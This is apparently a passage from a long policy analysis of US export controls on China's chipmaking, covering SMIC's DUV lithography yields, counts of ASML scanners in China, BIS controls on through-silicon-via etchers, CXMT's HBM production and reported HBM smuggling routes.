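yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's 7 nm process has 0.14 defects per square centimetre, about double the figure for TSMC's N5 and N6 processes, according to Tom's Hardware. Each of the two logic chips in Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI processor of 2025, measures about 665 square millimetres. At that size, the formula gives a yield of 39% for SMIC and 63% for TSMC. Huawei cut the chips in its next processor, the Ascend 950, to about 400 square millimetres, which would raise SMIC's yield to 57%. Industry insiders cited by the Hindustan Times in December 2026 put the yield of advanced chips made with older scanners at about 40%, compared with a usual 80%. AEI cites yields as low as 20% for a 5 nm process at SMIC,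 with costs 40–50% above TSMC's, but those figures come from a March 2025 press report, published before SMIC had finished developing the process.

Low density makes low yield worse. A design that takes up 400 square millimetres at TSMC's density needs about 800 at SMIC's, so half as many chips fit on a wafer, and each is more likely to contain a defect. At the defect rates above, SMIC would get roughly a fifth as many working processors from each wafer as TSMC. Huawei can split the design into smaller chips and join them, but then it has to succeed at more packaging steps. From 2030 it plans to stack two layers of logic in its AI processors, which would raise the density without a better scanner.

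Huawei's newest processor, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Some of that gap comes from Nvidia's better designs and software, but lithography is the part Huawei can do least about. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that with their present tools, China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more".

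### How many scanners China has

The most detailed count of China's scanners comes from Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan, two former US officials at the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026), they estimate that Chinese-owned factories had imported 343 ASML immersion scanners by early 2026. About 270 were of the 1980i type, 28 were newer and about 45 were older. The count does not subtract machines that factories have since retired or sold abroad. Published estimates measure different things:

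| Source | Published | What it counts | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEI | April 2026 | Immersion scanners bought in 2024 | About 90 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | DUV scanners imported in 2021–2024 | About 180 |
| CTS, in Lianhe Zaobao | September 2026 | ASML immersion scanners imported from 2012 to early 2026 | 343 |
| Hindustan Times | December 2026 | DUV scanners in Chinese factories | At least 340 |

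The estimates are compatible, since CTS also counts about 90 machines arriving in 2024. It counts another 89 in 2025, at a cost of more than $13 billion over the two years. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (2026) points out that nobody can reconstruct these numbers from ASML's accounts. The accounts show 129 immersion scanners sold worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so the CTS figures would mean that China bought about 70% of them. That share is high but plausible because ASML was delivering a backlog of Chinese orders. AEI's figure is 70% of 129, so it does not independently confirm the CTS count.

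A few hundred scanners can support production of a lot of AI processors. Brown and Khan estimate that one 1980i could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-equivalents a year in a factory with enough other equipment. They want a ban on these machines, which gives them a reason to favor a high figure, but simple arithmetic supports their estimate. AEI puts each scanner's theoretical maximum at 2.4 million exposures a year. A 7 nm wafer with 80 lithography steps, twelve of them done four times, needs 116 exposures, so one scanner could complete about 20,000 wafers a year. At a 39% yield, each wafer provides enough working chips for about 15 processors, or about 300,000 processors a year. A scanner working at a third of its maximum would therefore reach Brown and Khan's figure.

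Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI processors in 2026, which at that rate would take only about 15 scanners. China has many times that number, though it also uses them to make ordinary logic and memory chips. So the shortage of good scanners lowers the quality of Huawei's processors but doesn't limit their number today. Epoch AI attributes the current limit to the supply of HBM.

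Memory uses far more scanner time than AI logic. At the yield above, all of Huawei's 2026 processors would need about 100,000 wafers. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT is projected to start 350,000 wafers every month by the end of the year, mostly for ordinary DRAM. It argues that scanners will limit how fast CXMT can grow.

### How far CXMT can go without EUV

DRAM makers name their recent nodes with letters: 1x, 1y and 1z, then 1α, 1β and 1γ (1-alpha, 1-beta and 1-gamma). In late 2025, CXMT was making 1z while the three leading firms were shipping 1γ. Zakaria uses Micron's progress along this ladder to estimate where CXMT will have to stop:

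| DRAM node | Lithography Micron used | HBM it allows | Zakaria's judgement on CXMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1z | DUV | Up to HBM3 | Already making it |
| 1α | DUV | Beyond HBM3 | Within reach |
| 1β | DUV with quadruple patterning | Up to HBM4 | Probably within reach |
| 1γ | EUV for one layer | HBM4E | Impossible, or possible only with very poor yield |

The hardest features to print in a DRAM chip are two sets of contacts. One set connects each memory cell's transistor to the wire that reads the cell, and the other connects the transistor to the cell's capacitor. Each contact has to land on its part of the transistor without touching the control wire buried beside it. As cells shrink, there is less room for error, and eventually a single EUV exposure becomes the practical way to place the contacts.

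Zakaria's claim that CXMT can reach 1β is the best supported part of the argument, because Micron reached that node with DUV. The main doubt is whether CXMT can do it with worse machines. Micron could buy any scanner ASML sold, while most of China's scanners are 1980i models.

It is less certain that CXMT will get stuck at 1γ. The evidence is that Micron put off EUV as long as it could and then adopted it, which shows that EUV was the better choice for Micron but not that it was the only one. Zakaria cites estimates that EUV saves 3–5% of yield on advanced nodes and 20–30% of the process steps. Losses of that size would matter to a company competing on price, but SMIC has accepted much larger ones in logic. If 1γ is out of reach without EUV, the yield must be far worse than those estimates suggest. The link between 1γ and HBM4E is also partly a matter of industry practice. A stack of older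 chips could meet the same standard, though it would probably use more power or hold less data.

The other obstacle is the base die, because chips made with DRAM processes struggle to drive HBM4's doubled number of connections at high speed. Micron used a 1β DRAM process for its HBM4 base die and reached about 9 gigabits a second per connection, while SK Hynix and Samsung used logic processes and reached 10 or more. A Micron stack therefore delivers about 2,300 GB a second, compared with about 2,560 for its rivals' stacks. For HBM4E, Micron has turned to TSMC for an advanced logic base die.

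CXMT would have to get such a die from SMIC, because TSMC would probably refuse the order even if export controls allowed it. Zakaria considers this a serious problem, since SMIC struggles to get usable yields below 7 nm. But SMIC can easily make the cheaper 12 nm version, and Zakaria notes that CXMT might use 12 nm dies for both HBM4 and HBM4E. These would be slower and use more power. A base die is also far smaller than an AI processor, so SMIC's high defect rate would ruin a smaller share of them. The difficulty of making advanced base dies is therefore more likely to reduce the quality of China's HBM4E than to prevent its production.

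The two obstacles make it likely that CXMT's HBM will fall further behind at HBM4E, but not that its progress will stop there. Earlier forecasts of which logic and DRAM chips China could not make without better scanners were too confident. The limit is also some years away. Epoch AI infers from Huawei's roadmap that Huawei expects Chinese memory to be between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of 2028. The EUV block does little to limit CXMT's HBM until the company reaches 1β.

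### When the older machine does the work

Immersion DUV is an older technology. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004, and the 1980Di is more than ten years old. But AEI argues that these machines now let China make near-frontier chips in quantity, and that the controls failed to prevent this because they focused on the newest models and on named buyers. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from another Washington think tank, makes the same criticism. The best immersion scanners are barred from all of China, but most Chinese companies can still buy the next best.

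Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and about half of the processors in that estimate use memory slower than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China's lithography scanners could support the production of several times as many processors, but only if China also had enough memory and packaging for them.

Still, AEI is right that the line between immersion models has held less well than the line between DUV and EUV. A factory can't make a DUV scanner's 193 nm light into EUV's 13.5 nm light, but the difference between a 1980Di and an NXT:2000i is mostly overlay, which a factory can improve by spending more scanner time or upgrading the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* relays a Financial Times report that Chinese factories are fitting better wafer stages, sensors and optical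 parts to scanners they already own. Graphien expected ASML to meet the limits by using software to limit the performance of the same hardware, which someone could later undo. In December 2024, BIS put controls on software that could remove such restrictions.

A rule that covers only the newest machines can therefore limit how good China's chips are without limiting how many it makes. It also gives buyers time to prepare. Chinese factories rushed to buy the 1980i after the Dutch announced limits on better models, and they kept buying it after it began to require a licence.

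The reasons for controlling EUV also apply to much of immersion DUV. ASML had 98.7% of the immersion market in 2024, and China will probably need years to make comparable machines in large numbers. If the aim is to withhold what China cannot replace, the age of the machine matters little. A wider control has greater drawbacks, though, because the same scanners print ordinary chips. The Hindustan Times reports that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics.

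A wider control would also come late. If 15 scanners can print a year's worth of Huawei's processors, China already has more than enough scanners for AI logic, though a ban on new sales would still slow the growth of CXMT and other heavy users. Supporters of a country-wide ban therefore also want ASML to stop servicing the scanners it has already sold.

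## The December 2024 control on tools that cut through-silicon vias

China's lithography scanners could print several times as many AI processors as Huawei makes, but the country lacks the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) those processors would need. A control that slowed Chinese HBM production could therefore reduce the number of AI processors more than another control on scanners would. In December 2024, BIS put two kinds of machine for making through-silicon vias under a country-wide control. Both do coarse work, and two Chinese firms already sell the more important one, the etcher that cuts the holes.

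### How a hole becomes a wire

A factory begins a via by printing a pattern of circles on the wafer. The circles are wide enough for old equipment to print. GINTI, a facility at Tohoku University in Japan, lists an i-line stepper for this job in its *200mm/300mm Silicon-Based TSV Fab Process Modules*. The stepper's light has nearly twice the wavelength of an immersion scanner's.

An etcher then cuts the holes with plasma, a gas of charged particles. A plasma that removes silicon tends to cut sideways as well as downwards, leaving a bowl instead of a shaft. The Bosch process, which the US standards institute NIST (2024) uses on its deep silicon etcher, limits this sideways cutting. The machine switches rapidly between a gas that removes silicon and a gas that coats the hole with a protective film. Charged particles strike straight down, so they strip the film from the floor of the hole and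 leave it on the walls. The next burst of the first gas deepens the hole without widening it much. Gray (2022), in a doctoral thesis at Swansea University, etched vias in a single continuous step instead. Gray explains that vias usually taper a little because a hole with a wider mouth fills with metal more reliably.

Silicon conducts electricity, so a deposition tool lines the hole with an insulator, usually silicon oxide. Another tool adds a barrier metal, then a thin seed layer of copper. The barrier keeps copper atoms from diffusing into the silicon and damaging nearby transistors. The seed layer carries the current for electroplating, which fills the rest of the hole with copper. If the top of the hole closes before the bottom has filled, a void remains and the wire may fail.

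The result is a copper plug that stops partway through a thick wafer. A grinder takes most of the silicon off the back, and a "reveal" etch removes the last of it so that the copper tips protrude. A deposition tool then insulates the exposed surface, as I-Connect007's *Imec and SPTS Partner on 3D IC Wafer Stacking Tech* describes.

Each layer of a twelve-high HBM3E stack has about 55 micrometres of height, including the gap to the next layer, so a finished via can be about 50 micrometres long. At the widths Zakaria gives, it is 10 to 17 times as deep as it is wide. The capacitor holes on the same chip are much finer:

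| | Through-silicon via | DRAM capacitor hole |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 3–5 micrometres | Less than 40 nm |
| Depth | About 50 micrometres | About 2 micrometres |
| Depth ÷ width (aspect ratio) | About 10–17 | About 40–60 |
| Material | Silicon | Insulating layers |
| Aspect ratio at which US controls on the etcher begin | 10 | Above 30 |
| Where the etcher needs a licence | All of China | Certain buyers and uses |

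A high aspect ratio makes etching difficult because fresh gas has to reach the bottom of the hole and waste gas has to get out. The capacitor hole's aspect ratio, like its size, makes it harder to etch than an HBM via. The shape of an HBM via is also old. More than fourteen years before the American control, Teh, Caramto and colleagues (2010) reported vias 1–5 micrometres wide with aspect ratios up to 20 in *300-mm Production-Worthy Magnetically Enhanced Non-Bosch Through-Si-Via Etch*. They used an experimental machine, though. A factory also needs to cut such holes quickly and to the same depth all over the wafer, and toolmakers spent years on that. According to *Deep Reactive Ion Etching*, the speed of silicon etching rose about tenfold in a decade while customers demanded more even depth on larger wafers.

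### What the entry covers

The control on via etchers is item 3B001.c.4 of the Commerce Control List. It applies to equipment designed for etching through-silicon vias that has all of these properties:

- it etches silicon faster than 7 micrometres a minute;
- the depth of its holes varies by no more than 2% within a wafer;
- it makes vias with an aspect ratio of at least 10:1.

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose 10:1 because it believed that ratio described vias in advanced packaging but not in older processes. It added the other two limits because high-volume production needs speed and yield. At 7 micrometres a minute, a 50-micrometre via takes about seven minutes to etch. A 2% variation at that depth is one micrometre. If depths varied much more, the reveal etch would have to remove extra silicon to reach the shortest vias, and the longest would stick out too far.

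A neighbouring item, 3B001.c.3, covers machines for the reveal etch, which must correct for uneven grinding and detect when the vias appear. No other item on the country-wide list mentions vias. Grinders for wafers thinner than 100 micrometres are on a much less strict list, 3B991, which by itself does not require a licence for China. BIS therefore put country-wide controls on two steps of via-making and left the insulating, copper-filling and grinding steps to the rules on particular buyers and uses.

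Etchers for capacitor holes do much finer work than via etchers, yet they are on another of the milder lists, 3B993. Etchers that shape the newest transistors are also on that list, as one of the seven items that BIS moved off the strict list because it considered them node-agnostic. An etcher for capacitor holes also helps to make ordinary memory, whereas BIS thought that a fast, even, 10:1 via etcher was specific to advanced products. By this reasoning, the best machine to withhold from a whole country is the one with the fewest harmless uses, which can be a coarse one.

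The entry for via tools is also less restrictive than its place on the strict list suggests. BIS judges an application case by case if the controls on advanced production do not cover the factory and no other rule on users or uses requires a licence. A Chinese maker of image sensors could therefore still get a machine.

The control also covers etchers made abroad, through the foreign direct product rule for the most advanced tools. A South Korean etcher above the thresholds would therefore need a US licence, but the same machine from one of the 33 exempt countries would not. The rule formally covers Chinese-made etchers too. But the US government does not expect Chinese firms to obey it, according to CSIS, so in practice AMEC can sell its etchers in China.

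The thresholds do not mark a sharp technical boundary. A machine needs a licence only if it meets all three, so one that etched at 6.5 micrometres a minute would not need one, though it would take only about half a minute longer to etch each HBM via. The aspect ratio threshold may become a problem too. In a sixteen-layer stack 775 micrometres tall, each layer has about 45 micrometres of height, so a via 5 micrometres wide would have an aspect ratio of at most 9:1, though Zakaria expects vias to become narrower as well as shorter. A toolmaker could perhaps design an etcher that fell just short of 10:1 and still worked for such chips.

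### The January 2025 count of vias

Such an etcher could still need a licence because of who was buying it. Six weeks after the December rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its definition of advanced DRAM in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

The December rule replaced the old 18 nm half-pitch test with a memory cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS took these numbers from an industry roadmap, which described an ideal chip. A standard DRAM cell has an area of six times the square of the half-pitch, so a half-pitch of 18 nm gives 1,944 square nanometres, or about 0.0019 square micrometres. Real chips of that generation had larger cells, so the new definition missed some of the factories BIS had meant to cover. In January BIS widened the definition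 to include cell areas below 0.0026 square micrometres or densities above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. By the same formula, the new area limit corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm.

BIS also added a third test, based on through-silicon vias rather than memory cell size. DRAM now counts as advanced if it has more than 3,000 vias per die (a single chip cut from the wafer). An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data connections running through its layers, and many more vias carry power. Patel and colleagues report that SK Hynix increased the number of vias almost sixfold in its HBM3E by spreading power vias all around the chip. Ordinary DRAM doesn't need vias, so the count separates HBM from other memory quite cleanly. It is harder to tell which older stacks exceed the threshold. Zakaria lists the number of vias on a current DRAM die among the questions he could not answer.

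The via count covers individual HBM dies that the density limit would not. Vias take up space, so HBM chips hold less memory per square millimetre than ordinary ones. According to Patel and colleagues, SK Hynix's HBM3 has a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for one of its DDR4 chips. A single HBM3 die would therefore fall below the density limit of 0.20, although a finished stack would exceed it. The via count applies to the die before stacking, which matters because one company can make the wafers and another the stacks, as Huawei's partners XMC and SJSemi do.

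A factory that uses an old DRAM process and a coarse via etcher can now count as advanced because of its vias alone. American firms then need a licence to sell it anything, including slow via etchers, copper-plating machines and grinders. The January definition therefore covers American goods for the whole via line, while the December entries cover two machines. In January BIS also extended its controls on a long list of foreign-made tools to factories making advanced logic or DRAM, even if it had not named them, again with exemptions for allies.

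"Lagging-edge" still fairly describes how finely a via etcher cuts, but the label is now a poor guide to how US law treats the machine or whether the memory it helps make is advanced.

The January definition, like other end-use controls, works poorly against customers who lie about what they make. The December entry covers fewer machines, but customers have less to gain from lying.

### The argument that China can replace the etcher

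Zakaria presents evidence that the control achieves little. AMEC advertises that its TSV300E can cut holes as narrow as one micrometre and as deep as several hundred. Naura has not published specifications for its PSE V300, but he thinks it probably performs about as well. He also notes that CXMT's via capacity rivals that of the leading memory makers. He concludes that China can probably make vias without foreign help and that this step will not hold CXMT back.

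AMEC has made via etchers since at least 2012, when it announced a tool for 200 mm wafers and said that two Chinese customers were already using it in production (*Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. Debuts New Etch Tool for 3DIC and Packaging*, 2012). Its later machine takes the 300 mm wafers that modern memory factories use. Moov's resale listing, *Primo TSV300E*, describes a system with up to three modules that each process two wafers at once.

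Zakaria doesn't say that Washington should drop the control. He expects China to catch up faster if an American administration reverses its export controls, but he means the controls as a whole. The case for narrower controls comes from people who write about chipmaking tools more generally. Semiliterate's *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China* argues that controls should cover only advanced tools, name specific firms such as SMIC, and have Dutch and Japanese support, with the aim of keeping China about two generations, or two to four years, behind the leaders. Reinsch (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argues that broad American controls push Chinese factories towards domestic toolmakers and suppliers in third countries. The Asia Society lists a smaller and clearer set of controlled goods among possible reforms.

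For via etchers, the argument is that AMEC can already supply the machine, so the control costs American firms some sales and gives AMEC customers without depriving CXMT of anything. BIS accepted this kind of argument in 2015, when it lifted its control on an older type of plasma etcher because Chinese firms made enough comparable machines.

The argument is right that the holes are easy to make, at least by the standards of chipmaking. Its separate claim that Chinese machines can make them well enough for HBM production needs more evidence than a minimum hole width and a maximum depth.

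### What a list of dimensions leaves out

AMEC's figures do not show what aspect ratio the TSV300E can reach. A hole one micrometre wide and several hundred micrometres deep would have a ratio in the hundreds, far beyond the 20 that Teh and colleagues reported, so the narrowest and deepest holes AMEC advertises must be different holes. The machine may well be able to cut a hole 4 micrometres wide and 50 deep, a ratio of only 12.5, but the advertised figures do not establish that.

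Zakaria writes that Chinese toolmakers have been able to "defy these parameters", but the specifications he gives cover only width and depth, not the other two American thresholds, speed and evenness. He acknowledges that Chinese firms may exaggerate their specifications or have lower throughput, and asks readers who know how well the machines work in mass production to contact him.

Low speed alone would not be a great obstacle. Suppose AMEC's six-wafer system etched at exactly 7 micrometres a minute, and loading, cleaning and downtime together took as long as the etching. One system could then process about 18,000 wafers a month, and a factory making 50,000 HBM wafers a month would need about three. If the machine etched at half that speed, the factory would need about four. These assumptions are rough, but a chipmaker with state support can afford an extra etcher or two. (Patel and colleagues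 call via tooling the main bottleneck in converting DRAM lines to HBM, but that tooling includes deposition, plating, grinding and temporary bonding machines as well as etchers.)

Low yield would be a more serious problem. Suppose each die has 3,000 vias, one failed via ruins the die, and nobody finds the bad dies before stacking. The top die needs no vias, so a twelve-layer stack has eleven dies that can fail in this way:

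share of good stacks = e^(−3,000 × 11 × chance that a via fails)

About 97% of stacks work if one via in a million fails, but about 72% work if one in 100,000 fails. Real designs tolerate more failures because they include spare vias and many power vias that do the same job. Even so, a machine that cuts slightly worse holes could waste a lot of finished memory. A badly shaped hole is also more likely to trap a void when it is filled with copper. Two machines advertised as cutting holes of the same dimensions can therefore be worth very different amounts to an HBM maker.

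For the same reason, AMEC's long experience is limited evidence. In 2012 its customers were using via etchers for packaging, on smaller wafers. A faulty via in HBM can ruin the whole stack, while one in an image sensor ruins only that sensor.

### Whose etchers are in the factories

CXMT's large via capacity is better evidence than a brochure because it shows that the company can make vias in quantity, but it doesn't show that Chinese etchers cut them. According to CSIS, CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for HBM in February 2024, ten months before the control and shortly after American commentators suggested controlling such equipment. Once the control was issued, sellers had until the end of December 2024 to comply. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that CXMT had probably acquired enough tools for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. If foreign etchers from this stockpile cut most of CXMT's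 vias, its capacity is evidence that the control came too late, and only weak evidence of what AMEC's tools can do.

CSIS and Zakaria also differ on how good Chinese via technology is. In December 2024, CSIS expected CXMT to gain experience in ordinary DRAM that it could use for HBM once Chinese toolmakers had mastered via technology. This implies that they had not yet mastered it, though CSIS's industry sources said Chinese firms were progressing faster in etching and deposition than in lithography. A year later, Zakaria judged that China was probably self-sufficient. Both could have been right at the time, but CXMT rarely makes public statements, so outsiders have little evidence of how much Chinese machines contributed in between.

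The United States cannot take back the foreign machines, as CSIS says, but it can make them harder to maintain. Item 3B001 covers components and accessories specially designed for the listed machines, so the control applies to many spare parts for via etchers. The plasma that etches the wafer also wears away the inside of the etcher, so a factory has to replace parts regularly. How much this hurts CXMT depends on how many parts it stockpiled and whether it can get copies made in China.

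Buyers could also get around the control by using suppliers outside the United States. SemiAnalysis predicted that if Washington restricted American dry etch tools, Japan's Tokyo Electron would quickly replace Lam Research, the market leader. The British supplier SPTS Technologies offers machines for both the via etch and the reveal etch, and says in *Etch and Deposition Solutions for 2.5D/3D Packaging* that leading packaging companies use its processes in high volume. Britain and Japan are both among the exempt countries, but their own controls may stop some of these sales, since McGuire says allied governments largely match the American country-wide list.

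These three explanations lead to different policies, though people who call the control useless often treat them as the same failure. If AMEC's etchers are good enough, persuading Japan to block exports of its own would achieve very little, and American firms are losing sales for nothing. If CXMT depends on Japanese etchers, the control has a gap that Tokyo could close. If CXMT is using stockpiled etchers, the control may start to have an effect when the company needs more.

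### What a delay would be worth

A control can be useful even if the substitute tool eventually works as well. A factory that switches to a new etcher loses production while it adjusts its gases, timing and later steps until the yield recovers. China is short of HBM now, so lost output means fewer AI processors in the meantime, even if the factory catches up later.

The delay lasts from when CXMT runs short of foreign etchers until Chinese ones can do the work at an acceptable yield. If Chinese etchers are ready first, there is no delay. If the foreign machines run short in 2027 and AMEC needs until 2029, CXMT loses up to two years of growth in via capacity. On the public evidence, a long delay seems unlikely to me, because AMEC had sold via etchers for more than a decade by December 2024 and has known since then that it might get this business.

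The control probably brings the second date closer, because it gives CXMT a reason to try Chinese etchers on its memory wafers. Reinsch's objection is most plausible here, since Chinese firms already make etchers and mainly need to prove them in production.

AI Frontiers proposes that Washington base its controls on the best tools China can make in large quantities. That is a sensible test for via etchers, and close to the one BIS applied in 2015. It requires evidence about yield and numbers of machines, which American toolmakers are well placed to collect because they compete with AMEC for customers. But they also want to sell more machines, so BIS would have to check their evidence.

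### Image sensors and ordinary packaging

Via etchers have many uses besides HBM. AMEC sold its 2012 machine for image sensors, LEDs and MEMS, which are tiny mechanical devices such as motion sensors. NIST uses its deep silicon etcher for MEMS, vias and microfluidic devices, which move small amounts of liquid through channels. Semiconductor Engineering's *Baby Steps Toward 3D DRAM* links to an article that also lists radio and power chips.

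BIS relies mainly on the 10:1 aspect-ratio threshold to keep these uses out of the control, and it works well for some machines. Komachine's *TSV Etcher*, a directory entry for a machine from the South Korean firm APTC, lists an etch rate of 10 micrometres a minute, well above the American limit. But the holes are 50 micrometres wide and 150–300 micrometres deep, an aspect ratio of only 3:1 to 6:1, so on those figures the via entry doesn't cover the machine.

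The threshold works less well for flexible machines. According to Moov's listing, AMEC's etchers can make holes from less than one micrometre to hundreds of micrometres wide. A Western machine with a similar range would need a licence even if a Chinese sensor maker wanted it only for wide, shallow holes. BIS might approve the sale, but the customer could avoid the wait by buying from AMEC. The United States would lose a sale without keeping anything from an HBM maker.

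These losses are probably small. By the rough calculation above, even a large HBM factory needs only a few via etchers, and many other users can buy machines below the thresholds. Selling a flexible etcher to a sensor factory also carries some risk, because the factory could resell it or use it to process wafers for a memory maker, as SMIC's neighbouring factories appear to share tools.

Repealing the via entry would mainly make it easier to sell capable etchers to Chinese companies other than CXMT. BIS would have to rely on sellers to notice when one of those companies was buying for an HBM maker. If CXMT's memory meets the January definition, American firms would still need a licence to sell etchers to the factories that make it.

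## CXMT's production of high-bandwidth memory, and what limits it

If memory limits Huawei's output of AI processors, any machine that increases the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) lets Huawei make more of them, even if the machine can't make fine features. Chinese firms have nearly used up the foreign HBM they bought before the United States banned its sale, so extra stacks from Chinese factories can go into processors that Huawei couldn't otherwise finish. By the rough calculation above, one six-wafer etching system can cut the vias in 18,000 wafers a month. At CXMT's present yields, those wafers would produce about 3.6 million stacks a year, enough for 450,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. Brown and Khan estimate that a 1980i scanner accounts for little more than 100,000 processors.

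The evidence for the shortage is good, but the argument also depends on through-silicon vias being what CXMT is short of, which is much less clear.

### Thirteen million stacks before the deadline

BIS announced the restrictions on HBM on December 2, 2024, and gave sellers until December 31 to comply. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimates that China obtained 13 million stacks in total. Samsung, which had failed to win over the makers of Western AI processors, supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in December 2024. At eight stacks each, 13 million are enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, about twice as many Ascends as Huawei made in 2025.

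Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out around the end of 2025. Huawei's output would then fall to the 250,000–300,000 processors that CXMT could supply with memory, although SMIC could make the logic chips for more than 5 million. They also point out that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not those on lithography tools. Beijing knows more about its own shortages than outsiders do, though it may also have asked for what it thought it could get.

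Huawei's output did not fall, and Epoch AI estimates that it will nearly double in 2026, from 800,000 to 1.5 million. This is partly because the stockpile lasted longer than expected, but more because Huawei designed a processor that does not use HBM.

### Huawei's processors by source of memory

Epoch AI builds its estimate from the memory up. Each kind of memory fits only certain processors, so the supply of each kind limits how many of those processors Huawei can finish. These are its median figures for 2026:

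| Memory | Processor | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Samsung HBM left from the stockpile | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

The 950PR is designed for the stage when a model processes its prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth. The 950DT combines the same logic chips with faster memory for the stage when the model generates its answer. So the shortage has changed what kind of processor Huawei makes as well as how many. Not every processor needs HBM, although the argument for via controls tends to assume that they all do.

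Epoch AI infers that Huawei's 950PR has no HBM, because its bandwidth is half that of the older 910C and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic to be HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* describes a card built on the 950PR as carrying 112 GB of HBM, and Huawei calls the memory its own design of HBM. If the memory were HBM in the technical sense, some Chinese factory would already be making HBM for half of Huawei's processors. The low bandwidth fits Epoch AI's reading better.

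Epoch AI estimates the stockpile by subtracting the memory Huawei has used from the memory it received. Thirteen million stacks of 16 GB hold 208 million GB, and Epoch AI assumes that 80%, or 166 million GB, went to Huawei. The working processors Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 contain about 97 million GB, but making them used about 122 million because about a fifth of processors fail in packaging. The remaining 45 million GB are enough for another 280,000 working 910Cs. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 to that number because Huawei saved that much of the stockpile by putting smuggled memory into some of its 2025 processors.

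Epoch AI bases its estimate for Chinese HBM on SemiAnalysis's forecast of how many wafers CXMT will devote to it. It treats the forecast for 2026 as the rate CXMT reaches in December, not the average for the year, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished processor. Both assumptions are reasonable for a factory that began the year at a sixth of its December rate, but without them the estimate would be nearly a million processors instead of 240,000. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's.

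Huawei's stockpile of Samsung HBM will run out. The 430,000 processors that use it hold about 55 million GB, compared with 23 million GB in the 240,000 that use Chinese HBM. Chinese production for Huawei would have to more than triple in 2027 just to replace the Samsung memory. If CXMT's wafer starts grow steadily between SemiAnalysis's year-end figures, about four times as many HBM wafers will be finished in 2027 as in 2026, so CXMT might barely manage this.

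Demand is growing in the meantime. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate.

### Memory that arrives attached to something else

US rules ban the sale of separate HBM stacks to China, but whether a package containing both memory and a processor can be sold there depends on the processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays an account by The Information, a technology news site, of how smugglers exploit this. One smuggler runs a firm that designs processors too weak for data centres. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors, and the packages are shipped to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers then carry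 them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops there heat the packages until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw away the processors. Many stacks crack or warp in the process.

Patel and colleagues had already accused two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, of supplying China with non-functional chips that carried HBM. In September 2025 they believed that the trade through those two companies had stopped, but other firms seem to have since adopted the method. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with the export rules.

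Nobody knows how much memory arrives this way. The Information's account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, seizures or company names. Epoch AI describes its figure of 80,000 processors as its least certain. It assumed that CoAsia's and Faraday's revenue above their normal level came from smuggling, and converted that revenue into memory at $15 per GB, or $360 for a 24 GB stack. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that a unit of HBM3E now sells for about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If the distributors' prices rose similarly, the same revenue would represent less than a tenth as much memory, and the estimate for 2026 would be far too high.

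On the other hand, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship processor, the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. This suggests that Huawei expects more than a small supply of that memory to be available.

The prices show that smuggling falls well short of demand. The four stacks in Huawei's 950DT card would cost $16,000 at the Shenzhen price. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the card, up 20–50% in two months. Cambricon, a smaller rival, raised its prices by 20–30%.

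Smuggled HBM stacks can replace those that CXMT fails to make, so controls on tools are less effective if Washington leaves the packaging route open. Closing that route would probably reduce the supply of HBM sooner than any control on tools could.

### Why CXMT makes so little

At the end of 2025, CXMT devoted about 5,000 of its roughly 265,000 wafers a month to HBM, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, another SemiAnalysis study. They expect about 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028, which would still be only a fifth of the company's wafers by then. CXMT therefore has enough DRAM wafers to make much more HBM.

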